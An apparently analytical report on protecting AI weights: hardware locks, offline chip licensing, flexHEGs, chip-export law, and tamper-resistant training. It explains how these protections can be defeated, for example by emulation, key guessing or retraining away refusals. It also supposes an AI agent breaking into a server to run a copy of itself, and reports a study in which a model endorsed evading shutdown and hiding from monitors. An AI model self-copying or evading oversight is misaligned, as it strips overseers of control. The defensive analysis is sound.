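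Protection hardly slows the arithmetic on the graphics processor. The delay comes from encrypted communication, which adds about 12 microseconds to every command from the main processor. In one artificial test that imitated a language model, the software sent about 181 commands for each step, and protection made it 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the whole step into one command, the slowdown fell to 4%. Traffic between graphics processors adds further delay, which helps explain why eight chips lose more speed than four.

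Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so independent replication would be welcome. They measured speed but assumed the security, and they excluded startup and attestation time. But attestation need not slow a model once it is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that handles attestation without otherwise changing inference, and it ran as fast as an ordinary protected virtual machine.

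Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated the protections of current processors. Intel and AMD responded that these products aren't designed to withstand such attacks. That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can touch the machines, but much less reassuring if the operator is the adversary, because a thief with a protected processor at home has unlimited physical access to it. A key service that accepts only machines in known, guarded buildings would reduce this risk, but a developer who installs a model on a customer's premises can't rely on that.

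### Binding a model to one device

Confidential inference ties the weights to approved code on a suitable processor. A manufacturer may want to tie a model to a single device, such as the camera or factory robot it was sold with. The simplest method is to keep the key in a security chip. Many computers contain a *trusted platform module* (TPM), which can use a key without revealing it.

In *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption*, Bang and Lee tested this in 2025 on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, using a software version of a TPM. They encrypted two important layers of an image classifier and left the rest readable. On another device, the program couldn't use the key, so it couldn't load those layers. On the original device, the first answer took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and later answers took no longer than usual.

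The classifier runs in ordinary memory, which is a weakness. Bang and Lee assume an attacker with administrator rights who can read that memory, and acknowledge that such an attacker could see the decrypted layers. The method protects files copied from a switched-off device better than it protects a model on a running device from an intruder. An AI with administrator rights on its own machine would be in the intruder's position.

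A *physical unclonable function* is a circuit whose manufacturing variations give it a device-specific response that can serve as a key, so the device doesn't need to store one. For example, when a certain kind of memory receives power, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending partly on tiny differences between its transistors. Two chips of the same design settle into different patterns, and a manufacturer can't make a second chip with the pattern of the first.

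The responses vary slightly between readings, so a chip also needs error correction. Otherwise a single wrong bit would produce a wrong key.

The Austrian research centre SCCH has tried, with industrial partners, to tie model weights to particular hardware. Its *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024) describes a prototype that encrypts a model's most influential weights with a key from one production machine. On a cloned machine, decryption fails and the model's accuracy drops significantly. But SCCH names fine-tuning (further training) as a major threat. As with the hybrid version of OML, a thief may be able to train replacements for the encrypted part.

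*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) applies the idea to chips that calculate in the memory cells that hold the weights. Because an attacker who opens such a chip may be able to read the weights directly, the design stores them scrambled and derives the key while the model is running. The paper assumes that the attacker never sees a response from the physical unclonable function.

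In the term "physical unclonable function" (PUF), "unclonable" describes the physical circuit, not its behaviour. Some devices use these circuits to identify themselves by answering a series of challenges from a server. *Rethinking PUF Design for Scalable Edge AI* (Li and Zhuang, 2025) explains that an eavesdropper who collects enough challenges and answers can train a model to predict the rest. The attack is harder if the answers never leave the chip.

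### Soft and hard locks

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues ran an early test of several locks that don't need a protected processor. A *soft lock* makes a model slower or less accurate on unauthorised hardware, and a *hard lock* makes it no better than random guessing there. The researchers assumed that the thief has the locked model but not the authorised hardware.

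Their soft locks exploit differences in how chips handle a compressed model. One common form of compression is *pruning*, which sets some of the weights to zero, and only some chips can take full advantage of the zeros. The researchers trained a model to work well at one level of pruning, p₁, and badly at another, p₂, by minimising

L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

Here L is the model's error, ε is the large error the developer wants on unauthorised hardware, and λ is the weight on the second term. They used ε = 5 and λ = 1.

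With an unauthorised pruning level of 50%, a small image classifier called ResNet18 was 93% accurate in the authorised setting and 10% accurate in the unauthorised one, which is what guessing among the test's ten types of object would achieve. On a test with 100 types, accuracy fell from 76% to 1%. The lock barely reduced accuracy in the authorised setting at this level, but some models lost up to ten percentage points when the unauthorised level was only 5%.

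Clifford and colleagues also tried to lock models to a number format, since chips support different formats. Changing from a 16-bit format to 8-bit whole numbers reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 90% to 28%. The lock failed when both formats had 8 bits. The model reached only 47% in the authorised format and lost just six points in the other.

A thief can attack a soft lock in at least three ways:

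- **Retraining.** At 50% pruning, the image models regained most of their accuracy after about five *epochs*, or passes through the training data. At 5% and 25%, retraining didn't bring them back to the level of an unlocked model. The thief needs suitable training data in either case.
- **Adding noise.** Small random changes to the weights restored much of the accuracy in some set-ups and hardly any in others. This is much cheaper than retraining.
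- **Emulation.** Software can imitate the missing hardware feature. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this roughly halved the speed.

Emulation seems the most serious of these for a valuable model, because a thief who avoided the cost of training it would probably be willing to rent twice as many chips.

The hard locks scramble the weights with a *fingerprint*, a number derived from the authorised hardware. A good transformation, according to Clifford and colleagues, has three properties:

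- *Destruction*: without the right fingerprint, the model does no better than guessing.
- *Encryption*: the scrambled weights reveal nothing useful about the originals.
- *Indistinguishability*: weights unscrambled with a wrong fingerprint look like real weights.

The third property is meant to make guessing the key slower. A model's weights usually cluster around zero, but decrypting ordinarily encrypted weights with the wrong key produces numbers spread evenly over the whole range. A thief can therefore see immediately that the key is wrong and try the next one. If a wrong key produces plausible weights instead, the thief has to run the model on test data to check each guess.

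One way to achieve this is to shuffle the weights, which leaves their overall distribution unchanged. Another is to spread the weights out evenly before encrypting them. If they follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each weight X becomes

Y = ½[1 + erf((X − μ)/(σ√2))]

where erf is the error function from statistics. After decryption, the reverse formula turns evenly spread numbers back into a bell curve, whether or not the key was right. In practice, a few extreme weights became infinite when converted back, which ruined the model. The researchers used a look-up table based on the actual weights instead.

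Under all three transformations, a ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 10% without the right fingerprint and returned to 95.4% with it. The last column below is the measured time per guess multiplied by the number of possible 20-bit fingerprints.

| Transformation | Destruction | Encryption | Indistinguishability | Processor time to try every 20-bit fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | Yes | Yes | No | 3.6 days |
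| Shuffling | Yes | No | Yes | 33 days |
| Encryption after spreading out the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 days |

One of the fingerprints counts the clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. It provides at most 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possible values. At one guess per second, a thief could try them all in about 12 days and would succeed in six on average. With 100 computers guessing at that rate, it would take about three hours at most.

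Two different NVIDIA cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same clock fingerprint, so a lock of this kind ties the model to a family of chips rather than to a single card. A thief may not need to guess the fingerprint, because they could buy or rent one card from each likely family and measure it.

A physical unclonable function can provide a device fingerprint of at least 256 bits. A billion computers, each making a billion guesses per second, would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try every 256-bit value, so a thief would have to obtain the fingerprint in some other way, for example by breaking into the authorised device.

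Clifford and colleagues warn that none of their locks is secure by itself and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They recommend using the locks in addition to encryption and protected processors. Driver updates and ageing chips could also change a fingerprint and lock out a legitimate user.

### Networks built around a key

All the hard locks described so far leave the correct weights in memory once the device has unscrambled them. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes a *Hardware Protected Neural Network* (HPNN) that avoids this. The developer trains the network using a secret key and can then publish the weights, because they give the right answers only on a chip that contains the key.

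Each bit of the key belongs to one neuron. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. If the neuron's key bit is 1, the authorised chip reverses the sign of the sum before applying the function. Suppose the sum is 3 and the function is ReLU. An ordinary chip passes on 3, while the authorised chip changes the sum to −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The network learned its weights with these reversals in place, so it makes mistakes without them. In tests on several image classifiers, accuracy dropped by 73% to 80%.

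But the key must stay secret permanently. Reversing the sign of a sum has the same effect as reversing the sign of every weight that feeds into it, so anyone who learns the key can change those signs once and get an ordinary network that runs on any hardware.

HPNN doesn't work well on language models. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied it to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and in most cases performance fell only slightly. Large models have so much redundancy that disturbing randomly selected neurons does little harm. A search for the key was also quite effective against sign reversals and recovered every bit of the key for one model.

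A language model's performance depends heavily on *outliers*, exceptionally large values that a few neurons produce. LLA ("logic-locked accelerators") finds these neurons and has the chip rearrange their outputs in groups of 16, in an order set by the key.

We can write the rearrangement as a matrix K and its reverse as Kᵀ, so that KKᵀ = I, the matrix that changes nothing. If a is the row of neuron outputs and W is the next layer's weights, the developer publishes KᵀW instead of W. The authorised chip calculates

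(aK)(KᵀW) = aW

which is the correct result. A chip without the key calculates aKᵀW, so many of the outputs meet the wrong weights. LLA also mixes the outputs together before rearranging them. Without this step, a thief could recover most of the performance by finding the right places for a handful of important neurons.

A wrong key made all four models unusable. Protecting 2,048 neurons required 7,168 key bits and added less than 0.1% to the computation. Li and colleagues then attacked their own lock, assuming that the thief could also query a working version of the model. The attack returned up to 86% of the protected neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, but at most 38% when 8,192 were.

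Each attack ran for at most two hours on a workstation with one graphics processor. A thief with a model worth millions could spend months and use many more chips, so the results don't show that the lock would hold. Li and colleagues also haven't built an accelerator with the locking circuit. They concede that a well-equipped attacker could train a replacement for the whole protected block, since LLA locks only one block and leaves the rest of the model readable.

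Each of these locks depends on a key that the chip holds or derives. A separate approach is to design the chip so that it cannot run any model without a licence.

### What remains possible with a perfect lock

Even if nobody could read the weights or extract the key, someone could misuse an authorised machine. An intruder who takes over the purchasing agent's server does not need to copy the model if they can send it requests there. The hardware lock would not stop those requests, but a filter inside the approved program would still apply to them.

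An insider could also approve bad code. Suppose an employee who can add programs to the key service's list adds one that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The processor will correctly report which program it is running, and the key service will release the key because the program is on the list. Remote attestation identifies the running code but doesn't show whether it is safe. The developer can require several people to inspect and approve each version, but somebody always has the authority to change the list.

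As with the permit schemes, a person who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, without access to the original's hardware. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a version of a small Meta model, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Later research found that such imitations often copied a model's style better than its knowledge or reasoning, so this isn't a cheap way to get an equivalent model. But the imitation runs on any suitable hardware, without the original's lock, filter or log.

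### Computation that dies with its hardware

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested a more radical way to tie a model to its hardware. Digital computers follow the same instructions in the same way, so a model can outlast any particular machine. Hinton called such computation "immortal". He proposed giving this up and using analogue hardware, which calculates directly with physical quantities such as voltages.

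No two analogue devices would behave exactly alike. Each would learn to use its own irregularities, much as a brain does, so its weights would be of little use in another device. Hinton called this *mortal computation* because what a device had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. There would be no key to steal, because the device would be a necessary part of the model.

Hinton wanted to save energy, not prevent theft. He thought mortal computers could use far less power and be much cheaper to make, because manufacturers would no longer need to make every chip behave identically. The disadvantage is that each device has to learn separately. A company that wanted a thousand purchasing agents couldn't train one and copy it. It would also have to teach any refusals to each agent and test them in each one.

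Training would also need a new method. *Backpropagation*, the standard one, works backwards through a network to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. This requires an exact description of what the network did, which isn't available for an analogue device with unknown irregularities. Hinton's alternative runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, and adjusts each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. On the small problems he tried, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation, and on several of them it did slightly worse on new examples.

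Mortal computation doesn't prevent imitation either. Hinton proposed passing on knowledge through *distillation*, in which a new device learns to reproduce the old one's answers. A thief with enough access could do the same, although the result would be an approximation.

Hinton soon became less enthusiastic. In talks and interviews in 2023, he said he had come to think digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, because thousands of identical copies can learn different things and share them by exchanging weights. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston developed the idea further in *Mortal Computation* (2023), as a basis for machines modelled on living organisms. The leading AI companies have continued to build digital models.

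## Can chips refuse to run an unauthorised copy?

A chip could refuse to run an unauthorised copy if it needed a signed licence before it would compute anything. This would work even against a thief who had the readable weights. But most of the proposed designs have not been built, and the most detailed one allows or blocks all computation without checking which model is running, so a stolen model would run on any licensed chip. It would also run on the chips that manufacturers have already sold.

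### How offline licensing works

*Offline licensing* means that a chip stops, or slows down, when it has used up the amount of computation its licence allows. The chip doesn't need a constant connection, because its owner can fetch a new licence over the internet or bring one on a storage device. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a version that works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a public key into the chip's circuits. A licensing authority, such as a regulator, keeps the matching private key somewhere else.
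2. The chip generates a *nonce*, a random number for one-time use, and the owner sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The chip checks the signature with the public key and adds a set amount to a counter.
5. Each operation lowers the counter by one. At zero, the chip stops.

A thief who takes the chip apart won't find a key that can sign licences. Old licences don't help either, because each licence must match a random number, called a nonce, that the chip generates. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences is about 1 in 10^25.

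The design fails closed, since a thief may keep the chip in a shielded room that no stop command can reach.

### A stolen cluster

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, each with a licence for as much computation as it can do in 30 days at full speed. The chips run at full speed for 12 days, and then thieves take them, along with the readable weights of a model. Each chip's licence still covers 18 days of work at full speed.

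If the counter is in memory that survives a loss of power, the thieves can run the chips for 18 days, or for 36 days at half speed, because the counter measures operations rather than time. In Petrie's design, the counter returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the thieves lose the 18 days as soon as they unplug the machines. They could use those days only if they took over the building and kept the power on. They can't restore an earlier count from a snapshot, because the counter is inside the chip.

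The thieves could still get licences through an accomplice. A nonce in Petrie's main design is a random number that doesn't show which chip produced it, so someone with 1,000 licensed chips could submit the stolen chips' nonces as their own. The authority could limit each owner to the number of chips they have registered, so the accomplice would have to leave their own chips idle, but somebody would have to check that the registered chips exist.

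An AI that copies itself may not need to steal any chips. If our purchasing agent breaks into another company's server and starts a copy there, that company will keep renewing its chips' licences for its own work, which will also keep the copy running. The authority could refuse the next renewal, but only if someone had noticed the copy, and refusing would also stop everything else on those chips.

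### Thousands of small locks

Petrie proposes putting thousands of separate *security blocks* on each chip, because a single licensing circuit would be an obvious target for a thief with a good laboratory. Each block has its own counter and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of the addition or the routing of data. If a thief disables one block without damaging anything else, the others still stop the chip.

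Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

Petrie considers the likely attacks. A thief could use a laser or a sudden change in voltage to make a circuit skip its check, but would have to do so in thousands of places. They could also edit the circuits with an ion beam, but most such tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and an edit might destroy neighbouring logic. It would be cheaper to write software that uses only parts of the chip without security blocks, so the designers would have to audit the layout to make sure this was impossible.

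The design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips by an opponent such as a secret project with a billion dollars. That goal makes sense if the danger is a large training run. It is less reassuring for stolen models, because OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model runs on one chip, and a thief might spend a great deal to unlock it.

Petrie earlier proposed offline licensing through *firmware*, the low-level software that controls a chip. This would be quicker to introduce because it uses security features some chips already have, but a physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it.

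### Can a chip tell one model from another?

Petrie's security blocks can't distinguish between models. Other proposals could in principle, but they would have to examine much more of what the chip is doing.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested recording a chip's work so that inspectors could find training runs that broke agreed rules. The firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of unregistered chips.

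An inspector could also compare a snapshot with a known stolen model. But the snapshot wouldn't stop the model from running, and a thief is unlikely to let an inspector in. Some of the necessary methods were still research problems, including how to prove reliably that a particular training run had produced particular weights.

The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed more broadly that chips or the hardware around them should contain secure mechanisms for enforcing rules, which would let a government change its export rules with a software update. In the same year, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND examined two specific mechanisms, offline licensing and the *fixed set*. In a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with the chips in its own group, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large training cluster. Neither mechanism identifies the model a chip is running,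 and a fixed set would not stop someone from running a stolen model that fits on one chip.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are the most ambitious of these proposals. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the system for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that would contain the AI chip and a small second processor that watches every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count operations, limit the size of a dataset, check a model's architecture or require a licence.

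An early description, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently destroying the device, and that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considered both building the system into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

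| Proposal | What the chip does | Can it tell models apart? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots (Shavit) | Saves weights for inspectors | Yes, but only afterwards | Design with open research problems |
| On-chip governance (CNAS) | Enforces rules that a government can update | Depends on the rule | Policy proposal |
| Offline licensing and fixed sets (RAND) | Stops without a licence, or limits connections to other chips | No | Policy proposal |
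| FlexHEGs (Petrie and colleagues) | Lets a second processor check the work | Yes, in principle | Design |
| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | Stops without a licence | No | Design |

A review of the field from April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical".

Petrie leaves licences for particular models to future work. A simple approach would be to include a hash of the approved weights in the licence. The chip would hash the weights it had loaded and continue only if the two hashes matched. The licence should list permitted models rather than forbidden ones, because a thief can easily change a model's hash.

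A list of permitted models would burden honest users. Training changes the weights at every step, so developers would need a separate rule for it, and every company that adapted a model to its own needs would have to get the new version approved.

The chip would also have to recognise which numbers are the weights. It receives a language model as tables of numbers and instructions for multiplying them. If an approved program lets its user multiply any two tables, a thief can enter the stolen weights as ordinary data. The licence would therefore have to cover the program as well as the weights, much as confidential inference uses a list of approved programs.

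### Finding out where a chip is

American lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are, mainly to stop smugglers from taking them to China. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, points out that one kind of location check could start soon because it uses functions that advanced chips already have, while some other mechanisms may need years of research.

The method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres from the server.

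If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. To make the chip seem closer, they would have to extract its signing key and answer from a machine near the server.

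Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an honest owner could also use such a check to show that their chips haven't gone to a forbidden buyer. But a legally exported chip in Singapore would still pass the check while running a stolen model.

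### The law in December 2026

The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

The committee's version of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after it becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. The term covers software, firmware and hardware mechanisms as well as periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, and the department decides which to require. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill requires neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, which is closer to the text than Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which describes location verification as mandatory. The department may also waive some of the rules if they would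 harm American competitiveness.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move smuggled chips out of the building before a periodic inspection, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is good and applies equally to the inspections that offline licensing would need.

The bill had not become law by early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. They also agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three are likely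 to become law. If that happens in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to introduce the chip security requirement.

A separate measure, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. It passed the Senate in May 2026, and *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported that it still needed House approval.

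The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

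On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them confirm the identity and location of their chips for government audits and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a small share of the millions NVIDIA has sold. A year earlier, NVIDIA had presented the software as an optional service.

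Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to these proposals that companies already use, but it only monitors. NVIDIA describes a program on the server that reports temperatures, faults and settings but can't change anything. At least once a day, it also checks a signed statement about each chip's firmware, though this check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on older ones such as the H100.

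Whoever controls the server can delete the program, and the chips will keep running. The missing reports might alert NVIDIA, but the company hasn't announced how it would respond. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA plans to inspect customers' sites but has disclosed no penalties.

### The dispute over kill switches

NVIDIA accepts some tracking software but opposes any kill switch in the chip itself. Heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported that China's internet regulator accused the company in the summer of 2025 of building kill switches and tracking functions into its chips. NVIDIA denied this and argued that no chip should ever have them.

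NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues mainly that a kill switch creates a single point of failure in equipment that hospitals, air-traffic controllers and many others depend on. It compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read people's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made users distrust it.

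Part of this argument is about secret backdoors, which Petrie and the flexHEG researchers don't propose. Buyers would know about the licensing, and the public could examine the design. Petrie's version also has no command to switch a chip off remotely. But hospitals and air-traffic controllers would still depend on an outside authority to keep their machines running.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does no immediate harm. But the counters return to zero when the power fails. A data centre that lost both its power and its connection would need someone to bring new licences before it could restart. Petrie suggests satellite links or physical delivery for such emergencies. A delay of several hours would be annoying for a company that trains models, but could be dangerous in air-traffic control. The authority could exempt critical users, but that would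 give thieves a good reason to steal those users' chips.

The chips hold no secrets, but the authority that signs their licences has to keep its private key secret. Anyone who steals the key can sign as many licences as they like, and if someone destroys every copy of it, the chips will stop for good. More backups make the key harder to lose but easier to steal.

Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign each licence. If any three of five parties can approve a licence, a thief has to compromise three of them, and the system still works if two are lost. Petrie also suggests different keys for different batches of chips. This would limit the damage from a theft but not repair it, because the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it after manufacture.

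**Government overreach.** A government that controls the licences could use them against political opponents, commercial rivals or other countries. Petrie doesn't discuss who should decide which chips get a licence. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes rules that several countries agree on and a fully open design that all of them can check. If three of five countries had to sign each licence, no single country could shut down another's chips, but any three could by refusing to sign.

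An open design also doesn't prove that the chip in a buyer's server matches it. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of chips and photographing their circuits, which would give other countries some assurance, though it would be expensive.

Human hackers or a misaligned AI might also be able to use the off switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to prevent them from using it to shut down other AI systems.

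**Privacy.** An on/off licence reveals little, because the authority receives only random numbers. Petrie acknowledges that even these might worry the operator of an isolated data centre, since about 10 kilobytes have to leave the building for each renewal and someone could hide data in them. A processor that watches every instruction is much more intrusive. In the flexHEG design, it is meant to report only whether the chip has followed the rules, and Shavit also aims to keep developers' weights and data confidential. Under both designs, the developer has to trust that the device reveals nothing else.

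### How long would unlicensed chips remain useful?

None of these locks would affect the chips already in use, except perhaps a firmware update, which owners would have to install. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continues and every new chip has a lock from a certain date, the unlicensed share of the total after t months will be

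2^(−t/10)

The unlocked share falls to half after 10 months, 10% after 33 months and 1% after about five and a half years. Retiring old chips would speed up the decline, while unlocked chips from other manufacturers, such as China's Huawei, would slow it down.

The lock also has to reach the market before it can help. Suppose designers start in January 2027 and the first chips arrive three years later. By then, the stock of unlicensed computing power will have grown about twelvefold, and its share of the total won't fall to 10% until late 2032. The lock might still be useful against a secret attempt to train a model larger than any other, since that would need a large part of the world's best chips.

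The estimate is much less encouraging for stolen models. The unlicensed share shrinks because the total grows, but the old chips work as well as before and can still run any model they run today. Data centres often use a chip for five or six years, so those from the end of 2029 would remain in ordinary use until about 2035, and a thief willing to pay for the electricity could keep them longer.

### Why small models fall outside the scheme

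A small model doesn't need a data-centre chip. Any processor that can multiply numbers can run one, if slowly, and Anthropic's researchers have split a 26-billion-parameter model across cheap television boxes. A lock on large AI chips would not affect a copy running on such hardware.

The designers deliberately left out consumer devices. Shavit's scheme applies only to large numbers of specialised chips, not home computers, because it is meant to detect large training runs. Extending the licences to phones, laptops and games consoles would involve billions of devices from many manufacturers, and a lost connection or a refused licence could stop an ordinary person's computer. It would also give the authority a lot of power over private life.

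This exemption adds little risk as long as only large models are dangerous. If small models continue to improve, more of the copies that people worry about will run on hardware that needs no licence. The remaining options for those copies are to build the constraint into the model or to find the copy and cut it off.

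## Can the constraint be trained into the weights?

Developers can train some constraints into a model's weights, and every copy then has them. These constraints work fairly well in an unaltered copy, but a thief can usually remove a refusal with a short, cheap training run. It is harder for a thief to add knowledge that the model never acquired. Developers can't train in limits that depend on a running total, a date or a command from outside.

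### Altered and unaltered copies

Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to refuse payments that look fraudulent. A thief who steals the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. If the agent instead copies itself to another server, the copy keeps this training because it runs the same weights, but it loses the filters, the monitors and the people who were watching it.

An unaltered copy computes the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, but its inputs may differ because the system prompt may be missing or rewritten. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested the effect of short additions to the prompt, using 76 written scenarios in which a model might evade shutdown, copy itself or hide from monitoring. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 82% of its answers when the addition stressed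 finishing the task without interruption, and in 3% when it demanded openness and obedience to overrides.

These were written answers graded by another model, and both additions pushed hard in one direction, so the figures don't show what a copy would do without a prompt. They do suggest that a constraint shouldn't depend on the system prompt if it has to work in a copy. The Palisade experiments also suggest this, since the copies' refusals depended on how the task was described. A developer can at least train and test the model without its usual prompt.

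An AI could also retrain its copy, perhaps only to make it better at some task. This can weaken the constraints even if the AI doesn't intend it to.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

In refusal training, a developer shows the model harmful requests together with suitable refusals, or shows it pairs of answers and rewards the better one. Training adjusts the weights to make the refusal more likely:

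minimise −log P(refusal | harmful request)

Further training can make the refusal less likely again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment led by Xiangyu Qi in which ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training. The experiment covered Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights were not public, but customers could retrain it through OpenAI's service. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that a few dozen examples could remove current safeguards within minutes.

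One explanation is that refusal training changes very little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that retraining usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" around them. This suits the developer, who doesn't want safety training to damage the rest of the model, but it also means that a thief only has to undo the wrapper.

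### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-resistant training* simulates the thief's retraining in advance and adjusts the model to withstand it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a well-known version called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They began with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard and repeated this loop, up to 750 times:

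1. Copy the current weights and retrain the copy on harmful material for 64 steps. A *step* is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.
2. Measure how much of the unwanted ability the copy has regained.
3. Change the original weights so that a similar attack would regain less, while keeping performance on ordinary material as steady as possible.

If θ stands for the weights, the objective is

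minimise over θ: λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the kinds of attack used in training. L_TR is small if the attacked model still lacks the unwanted ability, and L_retain is small if the released model still works well on ordinary tasks. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two losses. The objective is nested because attack(θ) is the result of training.

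Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further steps would take a lot of computation. As an approximation, TAR calculates which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original weights.

The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error very large for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Maximising uncertainty, so that the attacked model assigned equal probability to the possible next words, worked better. By the end of training, this blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

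They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about three dangerous subjects. Guessing would score 25%. The results after retraining are averages over up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before retraining | TAR after retraining | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
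| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

A model trained with RMU, an older method, scored 31.2% in biosecurity before the attacks and 64.9% afterwards, so TAR was an advance. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by eight to thirteen percentage points, which is a large loss for a model that someone wants to sell.

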